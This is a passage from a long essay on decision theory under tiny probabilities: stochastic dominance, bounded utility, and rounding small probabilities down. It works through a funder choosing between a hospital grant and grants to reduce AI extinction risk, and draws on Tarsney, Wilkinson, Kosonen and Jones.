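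The case for heavy tails draws on cosmology. One standard assumption about the universe's curvature implies that the probability density of its volume falls as the volume to the power −5/3, which is a tail index of 2/3. If the number of conscious beings grows with volume, and their lives might be good or bad on average, the background's expected value is undefined. The extreme possibilities that make expected value calculations fail thus help make one option dominate another. But the universe may be infinite, in which case a range measured in lives means little without a way to compare infinite totals. Tarsney leaves this problem open.

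### Spending on existential risk

Tarsney's first practical example is a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a billion. The risk reduction probably dominates if the background's range is well above 10¹¹ lives. If the reduction is only 10⁻³⁰, its expected value is still 10²² lives if the future holds 10⁵² lives, but it would dominate only if the background were vastly wider.

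Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, does a similar calculation with money. Public health programmes can save a life for about $3,500. Tarsney uses two published guesses to estimate how much the same sum could reduce extinction risk. The first is that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk of extinction from biotechnology by at least 1% of its current level. If that risk is one in a thousand this century, $3,500 buys a reduction of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The second, from Benjamin Todd, is that $100 billion would cut total extinction risk by one percentage point, so $3,500 buys a reduction of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both calculations assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk by the same amount.

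Survival may not lead to an astronomically good future, so Tarsney divides both figures by 100. This assumes a one in a hundred chance of such a future given survival, and Tarsney thinks a lower estimate would be too pessimistic.

| Cost estimate | Chance that $3,500 secures a vast future | Background range needed to beat saving one life |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 7 × 10¹⁴ lives |
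| Todd | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | About 3 × 10¹¹ lives |

Tarsney's preferred range, which counts animals as well as people, lies between the two requirements. Tarsney still expects a careful analysis to favour existential risk work, partly because even a 1% chance that Todd is right would be enough. At its high-cost end, SoGive's model of technical AI safety gives figures close to Todd's. At $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction, $3,500 buys a reduction of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, before any discount for disappointing futures.

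These guesses about costs and the background don't show that any particular grant dominates malaria nets, but they do show that a funder can take small reductions in risk seriously without accepting fanaticism. Relying on dominance also allows us to reject the strangest implications of maximizing expected value. At any moment, you might be carrying an unknown germ that could end humanity. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, maximizing expected value might require you to wear protective equipment to work every day and never eat in a restaurant. These precautions probably reduce the risk too little to dominate living normally.

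### If survival might be bad

Tarsney's spending figures treat survival as leading either to a vast good or to nothing much, and so leave out futures worse than extinction.

Suppose survival leads to a future worth V with probability 0.8 and one worth −V with probability 0.2. The campaign's net gain of 3 in a million then raises the probability of the good future by 2.4 in a million and that of the bad one by 0.6 in a million. Leaving the background aside, the campaign raises the chance of reaching V but lowers the chance of reaching at least 0, so it no longer dominates doing nothing, or even the research grant.

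Background uncertainty can stop the curves from crossing only if it is about as wide as the stakes, V. For every level of value, good futures must raise the world above that level more often than bad futures lower it below. Since good futures are four times as likely as bad ones, the background can be up to four times as likely to lie within V above the level as within V below it. A background with exponential tails meets this condition at every level if its interquartile range is at least V. A background shaped like the Cauchy distribution needs an interquartile range of about 1.25V. If V is 10¹⁶, the interquartile range of 10¹¹ that was more than enough for beating the hospital grant is 100,000 times too small.

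| Value of survival | Range of the background | Ranking by dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ | Campaign, research, hospital |
| 80% 10¹⁶, 20% −10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ | None among the three grants |
| 80% 10¹⁶, 20% −10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Campaign, research, hospital |

The background could have a range as wide as V, because other civilisations may have futures as large as ours. If there were a hundred of them, each independently facing the same odds as humanity, the range would be about ten times V. Uncertainty about how many there are could produce the heavy tails. But anyone who raises V by assuming that humanity spreads further would also have to assume a larger background to match.

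If there is no limit to how bad futures can be, even a very wide background does not make the AI grants dominate doing nothing. Suppose the value of survival has tails like those of the Aquila game, and consider a very low level of total value. Averting a catastrophe pushes the world below that level if the resulting future is bad enough on its own. It lifts the world above that level only if the background was already that low and the future is good enough to make up the shortfall. With exponential or power-law tails in the background, the second case becomes less likely than the first as the level falls. This result holds even if only 1% of futures are bad. The hospital grant still dominates doing nothing, so if dominance is the only requirement, the funder may choose any of the three grants but may not keep the money.

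Wilkinson seems to disagree, writing in a footnote to *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that failing to prefer a lower extinction risk when the future leans good violates a weak form of dominance. But that form applies only when one option has a better chance of reaching every level of value, and the campaign does not meet that condition. If 60% of futures are good and 40% bad, the campaign raises the probability of a future worse than extinction by 1.2 in a million, so it lowers the chance of reaching a value of at least zero. Wilkinson's similar footnotes about improving the present and improving the future are correct, because those changes do raise the chance of reaching every level. Dominance alone therefore does not imply that more survival is better when the future leans good, and that claim needs support from a rule such as relative invariant value.

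### When the background depends on the stakes

Tarsney's theorems assume that the background is independent of both the funder's choice and what that choice achieves. That assumption is doubtful for the largest questions about the future. If some fact about intelligence or technology makes most civilisations miserable, it probably applies to humanity as well. Humanity's survival would then add a bad future mainly to worlds that were already among the worst, and a good future mainly to those already among the best. A hundred civilisations that share humanity's fate therefore do not provide the independent background that the calculation requires.

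Tarsney's 2026 book contains a case in which such a connection changes the choice. A black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft. Two rival theories are equally likely, one on which the universe is full of other civilisations and one on which it is almost empty. The first ship works only if the first theory is true, and the second only if the second is, so each gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. But the first ship leaves a 50% chance of a universe with almost no intelligent life, while the second makes that outcome very unlikely. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second ship even if it costs more. Neither ship dominates, because only the first offers a chance that humanity survives alongside all the other civilisations.

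The same kind of connection can stop the campaign from stochastically dominating the hospital grant, even if survival is always good. Suppose the campaign can succeed only in worlds where the background value is above its median. Those worlds have already reached any level below the median, so the campaign doesn't change the probability of reaching it. The hospital grant does raise that probability, because it lifts some worlds past the level.

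The connection must be nearly perfect to have this effect. If the campaign were a hundred times less effective in the poorer worlds than on average, its net change there would be 3 × 10⁻⁸, still above the threshold. If the campaign instead works best where the rest of the universe is poor, the connection does not prevent dominance. Correlation is therefore a much weaker objection when survival is always good than when it might be bad. If survival might be bad, the campaign can dominate only if the background is about as wide as V and largely independent of humanity's fate.

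### Dominance as a backup

In *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), Nuño Sempere calls it "absurd" to replace expected value with dominance altogether, and proposes keeping expected value and using dominance as a backup when expected values fail. Sempere also suspects that academic incentives reward startling claims over modest improvements.

The two rules fit together well because, if one option dominates another and both have finite expected values, the dominating option has the higher one. Combining them also removes the permissiveness that Tarsney has to explain away. A rescuer would have to prefer the 50% chance of saving a thousand people to the 51% chance of saving ten, whatever the background. But wherever expected values exist, the funder would again have to accept fanaticism and could no longer ignore a 10⁻³⁰ reduction in risk.

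The bigger problem is that the main rule would seldom apply. If the funder gives Wilkinson's settlement model any probability above zero, the future has no expected value, so the funder has to use the backup rule for every choice that affects humanity's survival. If that model allows bad futures of unlimited size, dominance cannot rank the AI grants against each other, against the hospital grant, or against doing nothing. Under Sempere's proposal, the funder could still conclude that the hospital grant is better than keeping the money, but could not determine whether to fund AI safety instead.

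## Bounded utility

If the future could be bad without limit, stochastic dominance cannot rank the AI grants against each other or against the hospital grant. A *bounded* utility function, which never goes above some ceiling or below some floor, always gives a ranking. Suppose no outcome has a utility above 1 or below −1. Because probabilities never sum to more than 1, the good outcomes of any prospect add at most 1 to its expected utility, and the bad ones subtract at most 1. Both parts are finite, so the expected utility exists and doesn't depend on the order in which we add the terms. This holds for the Pasadena game, the Aquila game and the infinite list of hypotheses in de Blanc's theorem.

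The limit applies to utility and not to value. A world with twice as many happy lives can still be better, but beyond some point the improvement counts for very little in a decision under risk. A simple curve with this property is

u(v) = v / (|v| + K)

where K is the number of lives at which utility gets halfway to the ceiling. Well below K, utility is nearly proportional to value. Far above K, the curve is almost flat. With K at 10⁷, an outcome worth 1,000 lives has a utility of about 0.0001, one worth ten million lives has a utility of 0.5, and one worth 10¹⁶ lives falls short of 1 by only a billionth.

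### Flattening the curve without a ceiling

A funder who doesn't want to bound utility can sometimes still get a finite expected utility with a function that keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Suppose utility is the size of the outcome raised to a power g, with a minus sign for bad outcomes. If value has tail index a, utility has tail index a/g, because the function compresses extreme values. Expected utility is finite only if a/g is greater than 1, so g must be smaller than a.

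The Aquila game has a tail index of 1/2, so it needs a g below 1/2. Wilkinson illustrates the method with a square root and reports an expected utility of 0. But a square root sets g at exactly 1/2, which gives the utilities a tail index of 1, like the Cauchy distribution, so their average is still undefined. (The density he prints for them, 4a|u|²/(b + |u|³), has infinite area under it, so it is not a probability distribution. The correct density is 2a|u|/(b + |u|³).) A cube root works because it gives the utilities a tail index of 1.5, and the symmetric game then has an expected utility of 0. These errors don't affect his general point that a curve which flattens quickly enough solves the problem.

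However, how quickly utility must level off depends on the tail, and nobody knows the tail index of the future. A funder who uses the cube root and gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a model with a tail index of 0.3 still gets an infinite expected utility. Any utility curve without a ceiling has this problem for some prospects, however slowly it grows, because we can build a new St Petersburg game by choosing prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed this out in 1934, according to *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023).

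### The three grants

Let v count only the lives the funder's choice could affect, namely the patients and humanity's future. Survival is worth 10¹⁶ and catastrophe 0, as in the original example. The table shows how much each grant adds to expected utility.

| K (lives) | Hospital | Research | Campaign | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Hospital |
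| 10⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Hospital |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Campaign |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Campaign |

In the first three rows, survival brings utility close to its ceiling, so each AI grant is worth its net change in the chance of survival. The hospital's thousand patients therefore add almost nothing if humanity survives. They matter in the 10% of cases where catastrophe still occurs, which makes the hospital grant worth about 0.1 × 1,000/K. That exceeds the campaign's 3 in a million if K is below about 3.3 × 10⁷. In the last row, the ceiling is so high that the utility curve is nearly straight over the whole range, so the campaign leads by thirty million to one, as it did in the original expected values.

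The campaign ranks above the research grant in every row, because it stochastically dominates that grant as long as survival is good.

A ceiling and a floor on utility also limit the effect of guessed extremes. In the earlier expected value calculation, a 10⁻²⁰ increase in the chance of a future as bad as 10³¹ lives are good moved the campaign from first place to last. With K at 10⁷, no outcome can lower utility by more than 2, so the same possibility lowers the campaign's expected utility by at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶. The funder also doesn't have to decide whether the increase is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻²².

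The funder does have to choose K. In the heavy-tailed example with a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a bad one, the average depended on the largest future we allowed. With a bounded curve we no longer need that cutoff, but the result depends on K instead. Survival counts for about as much as 0.31√K lives saved for certain, which is what plain expected value would give if we ignored all futures larger than about 2.5K. The campaign overtakes the hospital grant when K passes roughly 10¹⁸. This threshold is so much higher than before because most surviving futures in that model are tiny. Replacing the cutoff with K is some improvement, because the cutoff described how much misery the universe could hold, while K describes how the funder weighs outcomes, which the funder can at least think about.

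### Lives that nobody can affect

The ranking depends on counting only the lives the funder could affect. Suppose about 10¹¹ people have already lived, with lives about as good as those at stake, and v includes them in every outcome, while K stays at 10⁷. Utility is then close to its upper bound even if the catastrophe happens. The hospital grant now adds 10⁻¹³ to expected utility and the campaign adds 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the campaign ranks higher by a factor of 3,000, although what each grant does has not changed.

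Adding the background lowers the value of both grants, but it lowers the hospital grant's value far more. The value of a thousand extra lives is proportional to the slope of the curve, which shrinks like 1/(B + K)² when there are B lives in the background. Survival closes nearly all of the remaining gap to the ceiling, and that gap shrinks only like 1/(B + K). The campaign therefore ranks first whenever B + K is above about 3.3 × 10⁷. If K is 10⁷, a background of 23 million lives is enough to change the decision. If the background is 10¹¹, no positive K puts the hospital first.

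Philosophers call this the *Egyptology objection*. It began as an argument against judging worlds by their average welfare, which would make the case for having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses it against theories that reject fanaticism, including bounded utility. Before choosing between a hospital and a campaign, a funder with K at 10⁷ would need to know whether the lives of the remote past were together worth more or less than 23 million good lives, and it seems absurd that the choice should depend on archaeology.

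With the utility curve 1 − e^(−v/K), adding the same background value to every outcome multiplies all differences in utility by the same factor, so it never changes a ranking. But this curve has no lower bound. It falls ever more steeply as outcomes get worse, and a heavy tail of bad futures makes expected utility minus infinity. Only linear and exponential curves keep rankings independent of the background, and none of them is bounded both above and below, so with any curve that is, the background can change some rankings.

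The funder can also avoid this problem by applying the curve only to the difference it makes, ignoring the rest of the world. The hospital grant then beats the campaign for any K below about 3.3 × 10⁸, regardless of what happened in Egypt. The drawback, as before, is that the funder will sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

Wilkinson's companion argument, about the ancient Indus Valley, does not count against bounded utility. Under some theories, a chooser who is unsure what happened there should prefer a long shot, even though they should prefer the safe option whatever they learned. A funder who maximizes expected utility cannot be in that position, because if the safe option has higher expected utility given every possible answer, it also has higher expected utility on average. For that funder, learning what happened there might actually change the decision.

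Tarsney's story of the two spacecraft suggests that it isn't always absurd for a choice to depend on remote facts. It seemed reasonable to prefer the ship that works if the universe is otherwise empty, and there is a sensible reason for this preference: someone may care a great deal that the universe contains some flourishing civilisation and much less that it contains one more. It is harder to see this as a reason to neglect a thousand patients on the grounds that people's lives went well in the Bronze Age.

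In practice, the dependence mostly favors the option with the higher expected value. If the background is much larger than the stakes, whether it is good or bad, the utility curve is nearly straight over the range the funder can affect. With 10²¹ background lives, the campaign again beats the hospital grant by thirty million to one. A bounded funder who counts the whole universe may then choose exactly as an expected value maximizer would, much as a wide enough background made the option with the higher expected value dominant.

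### A trap for the unbounded

The main argument for accepting a ceiling on utility despite all this comes from the St Petersburg game, in which every prize is finite but the expected value is infinite. Someone whose utility is proportional to value, with no upper limit, would prefer playing the game to receiving any prize it offers, so they know beforehand that the result will disappoint them.

Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how to make money from this. Suppose a donor holds a ticket for an improved St Petersburg game, which saves 2ⁿ + 1 lives instead of 2ⁿ. Once the result is known, the donor may pay $100 to swap it for a new ticket to the ordinary game. The donor will want to swap whatever the result is. Foreseeing this, the donor would rather pay $50 beforehand for a guarantee that the swap won't be offered. Declining both offers would have left the donor with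 the same ticket and $50 more.

A donor with bounded utility avoids the trap. With K at 100 lives, the ordinary game is worth about as much as saving six or seven people for certain. If the improved ticket saves three or five people, the donor may want to swap that result for a play of the ordinary game. If it saves nine or more, which happens a quarter of the time, the donor keeps the result.

The philosopher Jeffrey Russell derives a contradiction from the same pair of games. The improved game stochastically dominates the ordinary one, so it must be better. But an unbounded maximizer would prefer a ticket to the ordinary game to any result of the improved one. A natural principle is that A cannot be better than B if nothing we could learn about how A turns out would make us prefer it to B, and this implies that the improved game is not better. Anyone who accepts both the principle and dominance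 has to reject fanaticism.

The donor could make a plan at the start and stick to it, even when the swap looks attractive. Tarsney's 2026 book calls this dubious because it is unclear why an earlier self should overrule a later one who is thinking just as clearly. According to the book, the fanatic's best reply is that perhaps no rational policy can guarantee against such losses when a game has infinitely many possible results. A funder may also doubt that anyone will offer a swap for the future of humanity, but the exploiter only serves to expose an odd preference that would exist anyway.

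Many people reject fanaticism without relying on money pump arguments. The economist Robert Aumann observed that someone with unbounded utility would trade a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something sufficiently better and death otherwise. Tarsney quotes him as finding this "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility." Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it doesn't support fanaticism.

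### The devil's fifty thousand offers

Nicholas Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue against ceilings on utility with a case that also starts from a deathbed. You have one year to live, and the devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years and immediate death otherwise. That seems a good trade. The next offer is a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², then a thousand with 0.999³, and each looks as good as the last. After 50,000 trades, your chance of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die almost at once.

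To avoid this ending, you have to refuse an offer at some point or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. On the bounded curve with K at 100 years, you accept the first five offers, which take you to 100,000 years with a probability of about 0.995. You refuse the sixth, which offers a million years for another one-in-a-thousand risk. You would refuse it even if it offered a trillion years, or any other number, because 100,000 years already have a utility just above 0.999.

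That's uncomfortable to say about a life, especially someone else's. But Wilkinson concedes that a person may find it easier to believe that the trades must stop somewhere than to accept where they lead. He puts more weight on a principle of scale, under which an option that is better than another should still be better when we multiply every outcome by the same factor. Bounded utility violates this principle. A funder with K at 10⁸ prefers the campaign, but if everything is ten times larger, with 10,000 patients and a future of 10¹⁷ lives, the same funder prefers the hospital.

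Wilkinson thinks the violation is incoherent, because each extra unit of moral value is by definition worth as much as the one before. A defender of bounded utility can accept this and still deny that we must be risk-neutral about moral value, since utility measures how we trade value against probability. The ranking also stays the same if we count in thousands of lives instead of single lives, provided we convert K to the same unit. But the defender still has to explain why attitudes to risk should change on a scale of ten million lives, or a hundred million.

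Russell has also examined *separability*, the principle behind the Egyptology objection. It holds that uncertainty about distant places we cannot affect is irrelevant to what we should do here. Together with stochastic dominance, separability implies fanaticism, but in its most general form it also contradicts stochastic dominance. Suppose the same coin determines the outcome of a St Petersburg game on Earth and another on a distant planet, so that the two games together save 2 × 2ⁿ lives. Both games are then replaced. A second coin chooses one of the planets to receive a single life, while the other receives 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each planet, considered alone, now faces a St Petersburg game with one life deducted from every prize, so separability implies that the replacement made things worse. But the total is still 2 × 2ⁿ lives however the coins land, so stochastic dominance implies that the replacement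 made no difference.

So a critic of bounded utility cannot appeal to separability without restriction. The critic can limit it to distant events that are statistically independent of our options. Russell's example then no longer applies, since it requires outcomes on the two planets to depend on the same coin flips. The restricted principle, together with dominance, still implies fanaticism. Whether it deserves the confidence people had in the general principle is harder to say, because the idea that made separability attractive, that faraway things are irrelevant to our choices here, was not limited to independent events.

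### Small cuts in a small risk

A ceiling on utility does less than its supporters often hope. Tarsney points out that it limits the appeal of a tiny chance of a huge gain when the alternative is a certainty, but funders seldom face that choice. Survival is already fairly likely, and the grants change its probability slightly. When a very good future is probable anyway, a sure benefit will most likely go to a world already near the ceiling, where it adds almost no utility.

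In the example, the hospital grant beats the campaign for K below 33 million because catastrophe has a 10% probability without any grant. If the baseline risk were 0.1% and the campaign still improved the chance of survival by 3 in a million, K would have to be below about 330,000 for the hospital grant to win. This funder would therefore sacrifice more patients for the same small cut in extinction risk if the world were safer. Few people who adopt a ceiling on utility to escape fanaticism probably wanted that result.

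Tarsney proves that some result of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a rule always favors a sure benefit over moving a one-in-a-million probability from a worse outcome to a better one. There are a million equally likely states of the world, each with 1,000,001 units of value. Each step adds one unit to every state and removes 1,000,001 units from a single state that has not yet lost any. Every step follows the rule, since the benefit is certain and the loss has only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. After a million steps, every state is one unit worse than at the start.

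A rule that avoids such cyclic preferences must, somewhere in the series, prefer the small shift in probability to the sure benefit. Bounded utility is one of these rules unless its curve reaches its maximum. If it does, all outcomes above some level, say a trillion long and happy lives, count as equally good for decisions. Tarsney finds this implausible because a funder would then be indifferent between two certain futures above that level, even if one was plainly better.

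### Permitted but not required

Tarsney's 2026 book combines these arguments into a position called *constrained permissivism*. The St Petersburg trap rules out unlimited fanaticism, and the circle rules out a blanket refusal to let small changes in probability outweigh sure benefits. Within these limits, we may rationally maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value, but we don't have to. We may also have incomplete preferences, which leave some long shots and safe options unranked.

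This second permission matters to a funder who likes expected value but dislikes upper bounds on utility. Someone with a bounded utility function has already fixed the point at which to stop following expected value, but this funder doesn't have to. They may follow it in every choice that actually comes up, as long as they don't intend to follow it through a St Petersburg game.

The requirements allow a utility curve that is straight up to a googol of lives and then flattens, and also one that is nearly flat after the first thousand. Two rational funders who count only the lives they can affect may therefore set K at 10⁷ and 10⁸ and support different grants. Knowing that utility must have a ceiling, but not where, does not help either of them choose. Any agreement comes from counting background lives, since anyone who includes 10¹¹ past lives will favour the campaign at every K.

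### Growth against survival

In economics, the ceiling is on how much people can gain from being richer. Charles Jones has studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth from AI, and a simple calculation shows why the answer depends on that ceiling. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Suppose also that extinction has a utility of 0 and that a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. A $10 million value of life implies about that ratio for someone who has forty years left and spends a little over $40,000 a year.

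Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. The three curves in the table assign the same utility to today's consumption and the same value to a small increase in it. They differ in how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as c grows. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the utility gained from 10% more consumption exceeds 1% of the utility that extinction would destroy.

| Utility of consumption | Ceiling | Years before stopping | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited riches |
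|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | None | 40 | 33% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 7 − 1/c | 7 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 14% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 7.7% |

With logarithmic utility, society would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer, and even a 90% risk for an income about 3 × 10²³ times today's. If utility has a ceiling of 7, life today already provides six-sevenths of the maximum, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above one in seven. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI could also cure diseases, which would make more risk acceptable because longer life loses its appeal more slowly than extra spending.

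In the growth model, a ceiling on utility makes people more careful about extinction, whereas a low ceiling made our funder less inclined to pay for AI safety. The effects differ because a ceiling shrinks the enormous benefit in both cases, and society gets that benefit by taking the risk, while the funder gets it by reducing the risk.

Jones's separate model of how much to spend on reducing the risk depends much less on extremes, because it starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of GDP. In most scenarios in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the model gives no weight to future generations.

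An investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports some of the individual results, including one case that calls for about four times what the US government spends on defence. Halving the risk lowers the figure to 8.3% of GDP a year, and if the spending removes only a fifth of the danger instead of half, the figure is 5.9%. Valuing the lives of children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%. These shares depend heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. A ceiling on the number of lives that count would hardly affect the lower figures, since each person is paying to reduce their own chance of dying, but it could matter for a version that included all future generations.

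### Who sets the ceiling and the floor

Jones can use wages and safety spending to estimate how people value their own survival, but there is no market evidence for how much better a future of 10¹⁶ lives is than one of 10⁷ for the purpose of taking risks. Wilkinson raises this as an objection to using risk attitudes to fix undefined expected values. A curve chosen to make the sums converge is nobody's own attitude to risk, and someone would have to impose it from outside. The usual defence of risk aversion, that people may decide for themselves how much risk to take in pursuing their aims, therefore doesn't apply. He adds that we normally work out our attitudes to risk from simple cases where our judgement is clear and then apply them to hard ones, whereas this method starts from the hard case.

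Constrained permissivism answers part of the objection because it lets each funder choose a curve. But foundations act for donors, and governments act for citizens. Those donors and citizens probably have no view about K, so whoever builds the spreadsheet ends up choosing it.

The floor raises a sharper moral problem, because it limits how much suffering can count. Let us measure both bounds in lives, so that no good future ever counts for more than C lives and no bad one for more than F lives, while small gains and losses count in full. If survival leads to a future far beyond either bound, and that future is good with probability p, then survival counts for about

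pC − (1 − p)F

With equal bounds, survival is worth having whenever a good future is more likely than a bad one, even if the bad one would be a million times larger. Someone who thinks that the worst suffering matters more than the greatest happiness can make the floor deeper. At p = 0.8, survival becomes bad on balance if F is more than four times C, and both AI grants then do harm. In the heavy-tailed 60/40 future, this happens when F is more than 2.25 times C, the same ratio that determined whether survival was good when we cut off the largest futures. Bounding utility shifts the disagreement from how much misery the universe could hold to how much weight to give it, which people with the same forecasts can dispute indefinitely.

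A floor also encourages gambling once things are bad. With both bounds at ten million lives, a certain future of a billion miserable lives has a utility of −0.99. A gamble with a 98% chance of 10¹⁶ miserable lives and a 2% chance of extinction has an expected utility of −0.98. The funder would choose the gamble, accepting a 98% chance of ten million times as much misery for a 2% chance of none.

Many people will want to remove the floor and keep the ceiling so that suffering counts in full, but then a tiny chance of a very bad future can make extinction the better outcome. With C at ten million and a possible bad future of 10¹⁶ lives, a chance of just over one in a billion that survival leads to that future is enough. If bad futures have a heavy tail with an index of 1 or less, every option that leaves humanity any chance of survival has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the funder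 can no longer rank the three grants.

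## Rounding small probabilities down to zero

If utility has no floor, a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh everything else. A funder can avoid this by *rounding down*, which means picking a threshold and treating every probability below it as zero when making the decision. Utility can then stay proportional to value. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested rounding down for his own St Petersburg puzzle, writing that very unlikely cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The philosopher Nick Smith argued in 2014 that we may ignore very small probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that we must.

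Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports why Monton prefers rounding small probabilities down to zero to putting a ceiling on utility. With a ceiling, people added to a large population count for almost nothing, and Monton thinks their welfare matters however many others there are. He also insists on rounding small probabilities to zero rather than only reducing them, because a large enough prize could always offset the reduction.

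### What to ignore

The simplest procedure is to delete every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and calculate the expected value. Someone who follows this rule sees no advantage in a free one-in-a-million chance of a prize. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties corrects that mistake but not others. Suppose the threshold is 3%. Ticket A has a 50% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying $100. Ticket B pays the same as A, except that in one of the 50 cases out of 100 where A pays $10, B pays $100. The rule ignores the $100 prize on both tickets, and after rescaling, A is worth $5.05 and B only $5. Someone following the rule would therefore choose A, although B never pays less and sometimes pays more.

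We could instead ignore unlikely states of the world. That ranks B above A, but preferences can then form a cycle. Kosonen imagines drawing a random number from 1 to 100 and ignoring states with a probability below 2%. Ticket D pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise, E always pays $10, and F pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise. D beats E because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count. E beats F because F has only a 1% chance of paying $1,000. But F beats D. They pay the same on a 1 and different amounts on a 2, so those are now separate states, each too unlikely to count. On every other number, F pays $1 and D pays nothing.

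Cutting the tails avoids both problems. We order an option's outcomes from worst to best and remove probability equal to the threshold from each end. A similar method, *stochastic discounting*, keeps that probability but caps extreme gains at the largest gain we have a non-negligible chance of reaching, and does the same for losses. Under either method, A and B tie, and the tie-break correctly picks B. The research group Rethink Priorities cuts tails in its portfolio tool for donors, as Hayley Clatterbuck explains in the group's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*.

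### Where to put the threshold

Early proposals based the threshold on dangers that sensible people ignore. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton derives his threshold from what he would pay to play the St Petersburg game. He would pay $50 even if each extra dollar were worth as much to him as the last, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. Buffon's threshold is about two hundred billion times higher.

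Smith proposes no universal threshold. He compares rounding down to the tolerance in a building plan, where a board meant to be 10.5 cm wide can be a couple of millimetres out without harming the building. Clatterbuck replies that a builder can explain why two millimetres don't matter, perhaps because the fixings still hold, whereas critics deny that ignoring small probabilities is harmless. Monton thinks each person may choose a threshold. Kosonen finds that reasonable for people's own gambles but less so for judging which option is morally better, as a funder must.

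Ordinary safety practice counts against the higher thresholds. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. Its main example, aviation, involves even smaller risks. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Any single precaution, such as a pilot's refresher training, removes only part of that risk, but few people think such precautions are a waste of time.

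### Restoring an average

Only some versions of rounding down give an expected value to the Aquila game, Wilkinson's heavy-tailed model of the future. The game's probability distribution is continuous, so each exact value has a probability of zero. If we drop each outcome whose own probability is below some threshold, we drop all of them and have nothing left to average. Dropping unlikely states fails for the same reason, and lowering the threshold doesn't help in either case.

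*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. But in the Aquila game, the last group on each side has to stretch to infinity and has an infinite average, so the sum is undefined again. Groups of a fixed width avoid this problem, because the distant ones are too unlikely to count and the remaining good and bad groups cancel to give zero. But if 60% of futures are good and 40% bad, with the same tails as before, making the groups a thousand times wider can raise the overall average about tenfold.

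Cutting the tails always leaves a finite average, because only outcomes between two fixed limits remain. Stochastic discounting also always gives a finite average. Cutting the tails is in effect Wilkinson's invariant value with cuts of a fixed size instead of cuts that shrink towards zero. With the tails cut, the campaign in the 60/40 future adds about 0.01 lives at Buffon's threshold and about two billion at Monton's. The hospital grant adds 1,000 at either, so the ranking depends on the threshold, much as it depended on the size of the largest possible future under plain expected value.

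### The three grants

Suppose V is 10¹⁶ again, and the funder applies the threshold to the difference each grant makes. The table gives each AI grant's value in lives. The hospital grant is worth 1,000 lives in every row.

| Threshold | Research, dropping outcomes | Campaign, dropping outcomes | Research, cutting tails | Campaign, cutting tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
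| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

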